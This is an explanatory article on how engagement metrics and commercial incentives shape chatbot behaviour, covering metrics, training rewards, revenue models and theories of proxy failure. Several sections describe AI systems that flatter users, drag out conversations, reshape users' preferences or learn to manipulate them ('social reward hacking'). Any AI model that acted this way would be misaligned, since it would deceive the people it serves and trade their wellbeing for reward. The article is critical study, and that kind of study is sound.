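# Engagement optimization and commercial incentives in conversational AI

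## Engagement metrics and how they reach a chatbot's behaviour

Engagement optimization means changing a product so that people use it more often or for longer. Websites, games and social networks have done this for years, and several chatbot companies now do too. Current chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next. Because the model writes each reply anew, a company can adjust the chatbot's tone, opinions and readiness to disagree, as well as the buttons and layout around it.

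Assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose chatbots sold mainly for help with tasks and questions. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, sell a chatbot as a friend, partner or fictional character. Developers judge success differently for the two kinds of product. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta built the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They note that developers can optimise assistants for tests with right answers, in mathematics or programming for example, but that social chat has no comparable standard. Their team took engagement as its target. The makers of the companion app Chai had done so earlier. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) call engagement and entertainment the critical property to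 optimise in a social chatbot.

Users of the Meta AI assistant can put a heart on a reply they like. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the hearts clustered in conversations about recommendations, personal writing and "AI bonding".

### What companies count

Daily active users are the different people who use a product on a given day; weekly and monthly counts work the same way. Session length is how long one continuous stretch of use lasts, in minutes or messages. Irvine and colleagues use "mean conversation length", the number of messages a user sends per conversation, averaged over all conversations. Retention is the share of new users who are still using the product a given number of days later.

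If 10,000 people try a chatbot for the first time on the same day and 1,000 of them use it on day 30, its day-30 retention is 10%. If a new version brings a 30% relative rise, 1,300 return and retention is 13%, three percentage points higher. Companies tend to publish the relative figure. Irvine and colleagues reported a relative rise of more than 30% at Chai, comparing groups of at least 10,000 new users. Without the starting rate, a 30% rise could mean one extra person in every hundred, or ten.

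Companies also define retention differently. *Sports Agent* (2026), which describes a chatbot for sports data, defines day-7 retention as the share of people who return exactly seven days after their first visit. Han and colleagues count anyone who is active at some point between days 8 and 14 as retained. Someone who comes back only on day 8 would therefore count as retained under Han and colleagues' definition but not under the one in *Sports Agent*.

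Meta's character team measures engagement by breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days on which a person in the test uses the product. Depth is the average amount of use among those who use it at least once. If 100 people in a week-long test use the product on 210 of 700 possible person-days, breadth is 30%. If 60 of them use it at least once and send 1,800 messages in total, depth is 30 messages. The two measures can move differently. Nie and colleagues report one version that raised breadth by about 4% and depth by 18%, so most of its effect was heavier use by people who were already using the product.

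Businesses usually want to raise retention more than any other metric, but it is hard to optimize directly. Irvine and colleagues note that day-30 retention takes thirty days to measure, and each group of users has to stay with the same chatbot throughout. Retention is also a weak guide to choosing individual replies. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. In simulated conversations, picking each reply by how likely it made the user to return raised predicted retention less than half as much as picking replies by a blend of 26 signals, including whether the user agreed, complained or disengaged. A single reply hardly changes the odds that a user returns the next week, but it does affect what they type next. Developers therefore use proxies,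 which they can measure quickly and which stand in for the outcome they want.

### How a company updates a chatbot

The clearest public account of the process is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company wrote after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had made five major updates to that model in about a year, each combining smaller changes that staff had first tested separately.

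OpenAI starts with a pre-trained model, which has learned from text in general and has no particular manner of answering. It then fine-tunes the model to imitate example answers written by people or earlier models. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and OpenAI scores them using a set of reward signals. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses how much each signal counts, and says that the set of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

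OpenAI then tests the candidate offline, without real users, through safety checks, hours of hands-on use by staff, and question sets on mathematics, coding and conversation. If the candidate passes, OpenAI runs an A/B test. It gives the new model to a small number of users and compares the two versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", a term it does not define. It then decides whether to launch.

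An A/B test should assign users to versions at random. The *Sports Agent* comparison instead used July figures for the old system and October figures for the improved one. Day-7 retention was 2.39 times as high for the improved system, but the sporting calendar could account for some of the increase.

### Three routes from a metric to a reply

An engagement metric can affect a chatbot's behaviour through the training reward, the choice of which version to launch, or the features around the model. Evidence about one route often doesn't apply to the other two.

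The training reward is the most direct route. Training needs a score for every reply, which weekly use doesn't provide, so developers use a reward model, a second model trained to predict which replies people will rate highly or continue talking to. Han and colleagues looked for a click that correlated with retention. Among new users of Meta AI, a share of hearts ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, though people who give hearts may have stayed anyway. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and added its score to the training reward, where helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The heart score had a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another, and the most visible result was a more cheerful tone.

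Chai used such a score without retraining the chatbot. The reward model learned from past conversations which replies had kept people talking, the chatbot drafted several answers to each message, and the user saw only the one with the highest score. Meta's character team got its main reward from paid annotators, whom it instructed to rank pairs of replies by how engaging they were.

Engagement metrics also affect a chatbot's behaviour through launch decisions. Nie and colleagues ran a seven-day A/B test for every model update, typically with 10% of traffic on each side, and judged success mainly by the change in breadth and depth of engagement. Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch raised engagement. Han and colleagues propose a faster method that would let a team reject a candidate before any user sees it. Across ten versions of the model, the average heart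 score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users later gave. The researchers recommend using the score alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because it mostly captures positive tone.

Selection of this kind can shape a chatbot even when the training reward does not include engagement. Suppose a team's candidate versions differ slightly, by chance, in how much they flatter users. If flattery brings people back and the team always launches the version with the best retention, the product will drift towards flattery over a few rounds.

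Engagement metrics can also influence the features around the model, including notifications and messages that a chatbot sends unprompted. Meta let its characters make pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% in an A/B test. The next version let characters make pictures without being asked when this would liven up the conversation, which, along with other changes, added 2.1%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a router that picks which model answers a question and learns partly from when users switch models and which responses they prefer. Some features discourage heavy use, such as the break reminders that OpenAI added to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025.

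### Sycophancy, warmth and warranted agreement

Sycophancy is the behaviour that people most often blame on engagement metrics. It means agreement, praise or validation that the facts or the user's interests do not warrant. A reply can be sycophantic without having a warm (friendly and caring) tone, and vice versa.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for sycophancy with three conditions. The user has to give a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves. The reply has to move towards that cue, and doing so has to make it less honest or rigorous, for instance by leaving a shaky premise unexamined or a needed correction unsaid. Suppose a user is about to put their savings into a friend's restaurant and feels certain it will succeed. A reply that shares the excitement and then asks about rent and cash flow is warm but does not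 meet the second condition. If the user has shown sound accounts and the chatbot calls the plan reasonable, the reply moves towards the user's view without losing honesty or rigour, so the agreement is warranted. A reply that calls the plan brilliant without looking at any figures meets all three conditions. The third condition takes judgement to apply, especially to advice, where there may be no agreed right answer.

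Researchers have found ways to separate sycophancy from ignorance and from tone. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) examines only questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that ignorance is not mistaken for sycophancy, and it treats sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise as separate behaviours. In the experiments of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), all versions of the chatbot had the same instructions on tone and differed only in how they responded to the user's views.

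In practice, warmth and sycophancy can still occur together. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models trained to be warm gave wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often on plain questions, and about 11 points more often when the user had stated a belief.

A chatbot can become a flatterer without anyone wanting it to. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) contrasts human sycophants, who flatter to get something, with chatbots, whose flattery results from what their developers optimised. Two company reports suggest how this happens. Nie and colleagues noticed that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so a reward model trained on those clicks comes to favour flattery. They decided against using predicted thumbs-ups directly as a reward in reinforcement learning.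 In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, choosing replies only by how likely the user was to agree with them achieved 95% of the gain in predicted retention that the full blend of criteria did. The simulated users also wrote shorter messages, which the researchers interpreted as people confiding less. These are predictions about simulated people, but they show why a team that tracks only retention could produce a sycophantic model and mistake it for a better one.

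### Why people come back

Critics say that chatbots are repeating the course of social media. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, the week it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She made this argument in *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, a New York Times essay reprinted by the newspaper DT Next. She wrote that Facebook made promises about privacy and user control, which eroded under an advertising business that rewarded engagement. She expects the same pressure on OpenAI's rules. She cites reports that the company already optimises for daily active users, and infers that it "likely" does so by making the model more flattering. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental-health support, makes a related argument that a good therapist sometimes refuses to validate a patient, while a company that depends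 on engagement has a reason to avoid such refusals in its product. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many users regarded sycophancy as a deliberate business decision and others attributed it to the training method, though neither group was in a position to know.

Chatbots resemble recommendation systems, at least in the methods used to optimize engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest judges its recommendation system by daily, weekly and monthly active users and by time spent. Han and colleagues say that their use of hearts draws on recommendation systems that learn from clicks and likes.

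The companies answer that people return to things that are useful. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that the product is useful. When it announced advertising, OpenAI repeated that it "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" (quoted in PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users*). That statement covers only time spent, so a company could truthfully make it and still choose its models by how many people come back.

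Much of the disagreement is about what a return visit means. Day-30 retention counts someone who comes back with a new question about their taxes the same as someone who comes back to be admired, so telling them apart requires a measure from outside the product. Zhu and colleagues, who defend retention as one goal among several, point out that nobody benefits from a mental-health chatbot they have abandoned, and cite a finding that heavier users of Ash improved more on a standard depression questionnaire. This is the right sort of evidence to look for, although getting better may also make it easier for people to keep using the chatbot.

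## How chatbot companies earn money and what they count

Whether a chatbot company profits when someone comes back for another chat depends on how it charges. These companies sell monthly subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, often in combination. Meta also plans to take a share of what people buy through one of its products.

OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, notes that the figure had barely moved in two months and was about 20% below the company's expectations. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is an informal measure that projects a year's revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. Landymore (2026),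 in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes a method that combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use the products. Landymore also reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the latest quarter, which gives OpenAI strong reasons to earn more from its users or spend less on serving them.

### Subscriptions

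On December 2, 2026, OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying subscribers. About 1.2 billion people use it each week, so roughly one in twelve pays, as Faisal (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. In February, OpenAI reported 50 million subscribers, but that figure left out business plans, which had more than 9 million paying users according to DoNews' Chinese news brief *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Counting both groups, the total has grown about 70% since February.

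A flat fee is attractive because the company earns the same from a subscriber who sends five messages as from one who sends five hundred. It gains nothing directly by prolonging a conversation, and it keeps the subscriber only if the product seems worth the money. OpenAI's newest paid feature, dots, fits this argument well. Dots are AI agents that carry out tasks for a user over time. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes one finding that a television its owner recently bought is now $300 cheaper and preparing a refund request. A user who hardly opened the app might renew for a year because of that refund. But such an agent has to contact its owner unprompted, if only for approval, and OpenAI advertises that dots "find ways to help before you ask", so the company has a reason to start conversations as well as to answer them.

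What ChatGPT subscribers pay also depends partly on how much they use it, because plans come with usage allowances. The most expensive plan costs $500 a month, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI introduces dot personal agents, ChatGPT collaboration tools at developers day* (September 2026). After releasing its GPT-6.2 models on November 17, OpenAI mistakenly undercharged users for about a week. It then warned subscribers that the Astra model would use up their allowance 40% faster and the Sol model 25% faster, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026), a Ukrainian news site's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. An allowance that would have lasted 30 days at the old rate lasts about 21 with Astra. The most active users will more often have to buy extra tokens, the units of text by which companies meter use, or move to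 a more expensive plan. Heavy use therefore adds to OpenAI's costs until a subscriber reaches the limit, after which it brings in more revenue.

OpenAI told Forlini that its revenue run rate from large organisations had doubled in the third quarter of 2026. Employers who pay for a chatbot want finished work and care little whether staff are fond of it, so this growth weakens the case that OpenAI's revenue depends on users' attachment. But where employers pay by use, OpenAI still earns more when staff use the chatbot more.

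### Advertising

Advertising lets OpenAI earn from the eleven in twelve weekly users who do not pay. Tests began in February 2026, and MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported an annualised $1 billion at the end of August, after 200 days. *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (Rijo, 2026) found that advertisers could buy from one country in April and from 63 by September 24. In early December, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, put the run rate at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales of November 30, up from $2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). InternetUA reports that Friar cautioned that the higher figure extrapolates from one peak shopping day.

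The pre-holiday figure is safer to use. It amounts to 4% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, or about $1.67 a year for each weekly user. Advertising is therefore still a minor source of income and can hardly explain how ChatGPT behaved before 2026. But from now on it could reward OpenAI for increasing visits and messages, because each gives the company another chance to show an advertisement. Companies that sell advertisements gain most from conversations in which people are about to buy something.

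A few days before OpenAI announced the first billion, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that their ChatGPT campaigns were not performing, MediaPost reported. A company whose advertisers get poor results can try to match advertisements to users more closely, which requires knowing more about each user, or it can show more advertisements.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that the company will fund Muse, a free agent for consumers, by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. Under that arrangement, Meta would earn money from purchases rather than from time spent chatting, so it would make nothing if Muse talked someone out of buying a television.

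### Companion apps and paid extras

Companion apps draw on most of these sources at once. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) looked at six Google Play apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*: PolyBuzz, Character.AI, Talkie, Chai, Replika and Flourish. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and every app except Flourish sold premium add-ons. Flourish, a mental wellness app, is a public benefit corporation, meaning its charter commits it to a public purpose alongside profit.

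The researchers argue that subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases all give a company reason to prolong use, because each raises a customer's lifetime value, the total the company expects to earn from one person before they leave. They also observe that many companion app makers boast of sessions as long as those on gaming platforms, yet suffer high churn, meaning that a large share of their users leave over time. When most users leave soon, a company has to earn from them early, and an in-app purchase made during an intense first week brings in money even if the user later leaves.

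Companies can also charge for parts of a user's relationship with a chatbot. A former OpenAI researcher told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, users protested online that they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety. Someone who finds an assistant too expensive can take the same questions to a competitor, but someone attached to a particular character has no equivalent elsewhere, so the seller can charge more before that person leaves.

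### What OpenAI counts

For a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval. One of them, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. OpenAI later bought the company. Some colleagues objected to the tracking. Until then they had judged a product by whether the technology impressed people, and Turley recalled them asking why it would matter whether anyone used it. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team.

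In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. According to four employees with access to the company's internal messages, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

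The 5% growth goal is good evidence of what OpenAI wanted, since it comes from an internal memo that several employees described. It is much weaker evidence of why ChatGPT responds as it does, because OpenAI could have pursued that growth by making the chatbot friendlier, fixing faults, launching in new places or running a marketing campaign. The target was also modest for a product growing as fast as ChatGPT, which had about 800 million weekly users that autumn and more than 900 million by February. Linking the memo to a particular change in the chatbot's manner would require the test results that managers saw and the launch decision that followed.

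OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and says it does not optimise for time spent. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company is building ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their goals". She said it also pays attention to whether people return, because "that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

OpenAI's conduct partly supports its defence. In August 2025, the month it added break reminders, it also replaced its default model with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. A company interested only in usage would have had little reason to do either. But the October message described the safer model's weaker connection with users as a problem to solve, and the goal in the linked memo was a number of users. OpenAI could pursue that goal and still keep its promise about time spent. To hold itself to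 healthy engagement, it would have to set a second target, such as a limit on signs of dependence, and give it comparable weight.

On December 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the company's main metric would now be "time-discounted revenue". He contrasted this with "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, which "require a second step to turn into revenue", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, which draws on Bloomberg's report. Brockman also asked staff to plan around six months instead of two years. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI still intends to increase its weekly users.

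Discounting means counting money less the later it arrives. At an assumed rate of 20% a year, $100 that arrives in two years counts as about $69 today. The new measure could reduce the pressure to raise visits for their own sake, since a free user who chats all evening and sees no advertisements costs the company money and earns it none. But advertising is one way to take Brockman's "second step", and a short horizon gives less weight to losing customers in two years because the product was bad for them. Brockman also told staff to resist commercial pressures "which get in the way of the mission" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*).

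### Whether a flat fee removes the incentive

Simple arithmetic shows how far a subscription discourages a company from padding conversations. Suppose a plan costs $20 a month, each message costs the company two cents to answer, and a subscriber has the same chance of cancelling at the end of every month. The expected number of monthly payments is then one divided by that chance, so a 10% chance gives ten payments on average. Total profit is the monthly price minus the cost of answering that month's messages, multiplied by the number of payments.

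| Subscriber | Messages a month | Left after costs each month | Chance of cancelling each month | Expected payments | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional user | 100 | $18 | 10% | 10 | $180 |
| Habitual user | 600 | $8 | 3% | 33 | $267 |
| Habitual user, padded chats | 700 | $6 | 3% | 33 | $200 |
| Habitual user, padded chats and stronger habit | 700 | $6 | 2% | 50 | $300 |

The habitual user costs six times as much to serve but still brings in more profit, because they stay more than three times as long. Suppose the chatbot starts ending its replies with questions, and this user sends 100 more messages a month as a result. If the questions have no effect on cancellations, the company loses a quarter of its profit from this person, so the flat fee discourages padding, as its defenders would hope. If the questions also deepen the habit and the chance of cancelling falls from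 3% to 2%, the company makes more profit than before. It would break even at 2.25%.

The table assumes that more conversation makes people less likely to cancel, and its result depends on that assumption. Revenue from the habitual user would be only $80 if they were as likely to cancel as the occasional user. People who find a chatbot useful also use it a lot and renew, so a company could see heavy users staying longer even if padding conversations had no effect on cancellations. The high churn of companion apps is another reason not to take the link for granted.

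The incentive to avoid padding also depends on whether managers look at profit or revenue. Padding that doesn't change cancellations cuts the profit from the habitual user by $67 but leaves revenue at $667, so a team with a revenue target would have no direct reason to avoid it. Brockman's memo partly addresses this by linking revenue to efficient use of computing power, which OpenAI can use elsewhere if chats are short. That link discourages padding only if each team takes into account the computing power its chats use.

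A company that shows advertisements can profit from a longer chat even if the user's loyalty does not change. If advertisements bring in three cents for every message from a free user and each reply costs two cents, the company earns a dollar from 100 extra messages. If advertisements bring in only one cent per message, the company loses a dollar on those messages and does better when free users leave once they have their answer.

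## Theoretical models of why heavy use and wellbeing diverge

Under the assumption that economists call revealed preference, people choose what is good for them, so a company can learn what they value by watching what they do. Someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour could have read a book or phoned a friend instead, so the hour suggests they valued the chat more. Designers who rely on this assumption also avoid overruling users whose tastes they do not share.

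In the spring 2025 podcast episode *Mark Zuckerberg*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Meta's chief executive how to keep people's relationships with AI healthy. Zuckerberg answered that "people use stuff that's valuable for them", and that when he thinks a use is bad but the person finds it valuable, the person is usually right. Patel mostly agreed, but doubted that TikTok's users would say they were happy with how much time they spend on it. People can do something freely and often while wishing they did it less, and theorists have worked out what this means for a company that learns from its users' behaviour.

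### Two selves and one user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a model in which revealed preference fails even for a company that cares only about making its users happy. The paper compares such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl somewhere else.

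The user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and sees a series of items, such as posts or videos. In a chat, an item would be a reply. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self also decides whether to open the product, taking into account the extra time the impulsive self will spend on it.

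The model's outcome depends on four quantities. Value, v, is the average benefit of an item while the reflective self still wants more. W is what the user could have gained by spending the same time on something else. Span, q, is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants another. Moreishness, p, is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self.

A session has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net benefit of v − W. In the second phase the impulsive self keeps going for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These bring no benefit and cost W each. Adding the phases together gives:

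Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero.

Suppose each item takes five minutes, with v = 3.5, W = 1 and q = 0.75. The first phase then averages four items, or 20 minutes, and is worth 10 units. Version A has no moreishness, so the session ends there. Version B has a moreishness of 0.8, which adds 20 minutes worth minus 4 units. Users of B therefore stay for 40 minutes but gain only 6 units. An A/B test that measured session length would favour B, although A is better for users.

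| Moreishness | Average session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (version A) | 20 minutes | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 minutes | 9 |
| 0.8 (version B) | 40 minutes | 6 |
| 0.9 | 65 minutes | 1 |
| 0.909 | 70 minutes | 0 |
| 0.95 | User stays away | 0 |

A company that tracked only session length would see it rise steadily until the user suddenly quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that if you vary only moreishness, meaning how strongly the content makes the user want more, engagement peaks where the user's net benefit reaches zero.

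Their main result applies to any range of content a company might choose from. If the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for the user, it has either more moreishness or both a longer span and a lower value. In the second case, people take longer to get what they came for, such as when they watch a series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. This can happen without an impulsive self. A chatbot could have the same effect by spreading one answer over six messages.

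Kleinberg and colleagues also show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's benefit if no available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Moreishness is not always harmful, since jokes and a lively style may make a reply both harder to leave and more worth reading. If value in the example rose from 3.5 towards 4.5 as moreishness rose from 0 towards 1, the user would do best at a moreishness of 0.5, with a net benefit of 11.

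The model describes feeds, where the next video can start by itself. A chatbot user has to type something to continue, which gives the reflective self a chance to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to menus, where having to choose interrupts the impulse but the options can start a new one. Buttons that suggest follow-up questions resemble such a menu. If each of three suggestions has an independent 30% chance of appealing to the impulsive self, there is a 66% chance that at least one will.

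A user's tolerance for unwanted content also depends on their alternatives. In the example, a user will put up with an average of 10 unwanted items before staying away. Someone whose alternatives are worth half as much, perhaps a lonely person with a free evening, will put up with 24. As a product becomes more moreish, people with better alternatives leave first, and the average session length among those who remain can keep rising. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that companies track the number of users as well as session length.

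The model measures welfare only by what the reflective self wants, so anyone who thinks impulsive pleasure has some value of its own will see less harm in version B. It also assumes that users accurately predict how much time they will lose, and it leaves out habit formation. Kleinberg and colleagues cite field studies that found self-control problems among social media users, but the size of the effect in chatbots has to be measured separately.

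A chatbot can also mislead someone with perfect self-control. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a user who reasons correctly from evidence but does not account for how the chatbot selected it. A sycophantic chatbot picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis instead of examples typical of the world. Suppose a user thinks their theory has a 50% chance of being true, and each supporting example would be twice as likely if it were. Five examples raise their confidence to 97%. But if the chatbot would have produced five supporting examples for any theory, these five provide no evidence. The conversation feels productive because each example fits what the user asked for, so the user has no obvious reason to end it or rate it badly.

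### Goodhart's law

In both models, a proxy stops tracking what it was meant to measure. Goodhart's law is the general claim that this tends to happen when people optimise a proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 version, that a pattern seen in past data "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. For example, users may stay longest with the most helpful of a chatbot's existing versions, but that pattern may no longer hold once a team starts choosing versions by how long users stay.

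*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four ways in which a proxy can fail, from earlier work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the chatbot version with the best retention is probably less useful than its score suggests. In extremal Goodhart, the relationship changes at extreme values, so ten extra minutes of use a day might go with greater satisfaction but four extra hours with less. In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the proxy without affecting the goal. Satisfied people come back, for example, but notifications bring people back without making them satisfied. In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the measure, as a manager whose bonus depends on daily users might.

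The damage from optimising a proxy depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. If a team compares many versions of a chatbot, and usefulness and error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, a version that scores 10 points above average will be 5 points more useful on average. Picking high scorers therefore still helps. But if errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large ones are not especially rare, the highest scores come mostly from error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how, as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, further optimisation goes from useful to useless and then to harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also defines a case in which the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum.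 For chatbots, much depends on whether a few techniques, such as encouraging emotional dependence, raise engagement enormously without helping anyone.

Leaving something out of a measure can do more lasting damage than measuring it badly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who values several goods that compete for limited resources, and a system whose score covers only some of them. In its example, a content recommender affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The designer wants the highest total, but the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the score covers only revenue and quality, and no amount can fall below zero, the system raises those two to about 7.1 each and cuts the others to zero, for a total of about 14.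 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that optimising any fixed, incomplete score eventually leaves the designer worse off than at the start, provided the neglected goods can fall far enough and gains elsewhere cannot make up for them indefinitely. Updating the score as side effects appear can prevent this.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a means can lead a system to neglect the end it serves. For someone with a problem, talking to a chatbot is a means and solving the problem is the end. Suppose that a chatbot earns 100 points in training for a solution, and that the user then brings no new problem for about 50 steps. Solving problems promptly earns an average of about 2 points a step. If the chatbot also earns 5 points for every step of conversation, it scores higher by keeping the conversation going and never solving the problem.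 This result depends on the system maximising its average score over a very long run, so training that scores each reply separately is less likely to produce it.

In *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, Carvalho (2022) trained recommenders in a simulated toy society. Those rewarded for retention generally left the society worse off than those with better-aligned rewards, but not in every case.

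### When a system can change what people want

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user's tastes stay fixed. But talking to a chatbot every day for a year may change a person's tastes, and the company would then be judging its product by preferences the product had helped to form.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making. The standard version has situations, actions, rules for how actions change the situation, and a reward function that scores each step. The paper adds the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change that state, and each state has its own reward function, so the same person can score the same action high in one state and low in another.

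In their main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. He would score the first one at −100, but seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. A system that maximises only his next reaction would not show him any. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100, or 100 in total, so a system that maximises the sum of his reactions will convert him. Bob would object to this beforehand, but once converted he would object to having it reversed.

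Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward because it scores each moment by what the person thinks at that moment. Recommenders that learn to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective. The researchers prove that, in a simple setting with two possible cognitive states, a system that plans far enough ahead will permanently change the person whenever doing so allows a higher long-run average score than leaving them unchanged. It will do this however much the change lowers the score at first.

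Shortening a system's planning horizon does not reliably help users. A system that optimises for immediate clicks will use clickbait, while one with a longer horizon will avoid it because clickbait erodes trust over time. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Chatbot companies face a similar choice. Rewarding the user's next message could favour teasing endings that people come to resent, while rewarding day-30 retention could favour dependence.

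Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each. Scoring everything by the person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in. A therapy chatbot trained this way might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that its user endorsed at first but would otherwise have come to question. Scoring by final preferences places no limit on how the system may change the person. Their most cautious objective allows only behaviour that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no system, and in some of their examples this rules out doing anything.

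These results also affect attempts to replace engagement with a better measure. If a companion app has changed what heavy users want from other people, asking them whether they are glad they use it is open to the same objection as counting their clicks. Measures taken before people start using the app, or from similar people who do not use it, avoid some of this difficulty, but someone still has to decide which changes count as improvements.

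A conversational system can change people in more ways than a feed can. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, use the term "social reward hacking" for an AI's use of social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn short-term rewards (such as longer conversations or higher ratings) at the expense of long-term wellbeing. They cite evidence that people take advice more readily from those they feel close to. The behaviour can emerge from training without anyone intending it, and language models trained on the approval of simulated users have learned to manipulate some of those users. Kirk and colleagues point out that social reward hacking would also suit a company that set out to exploit its users.

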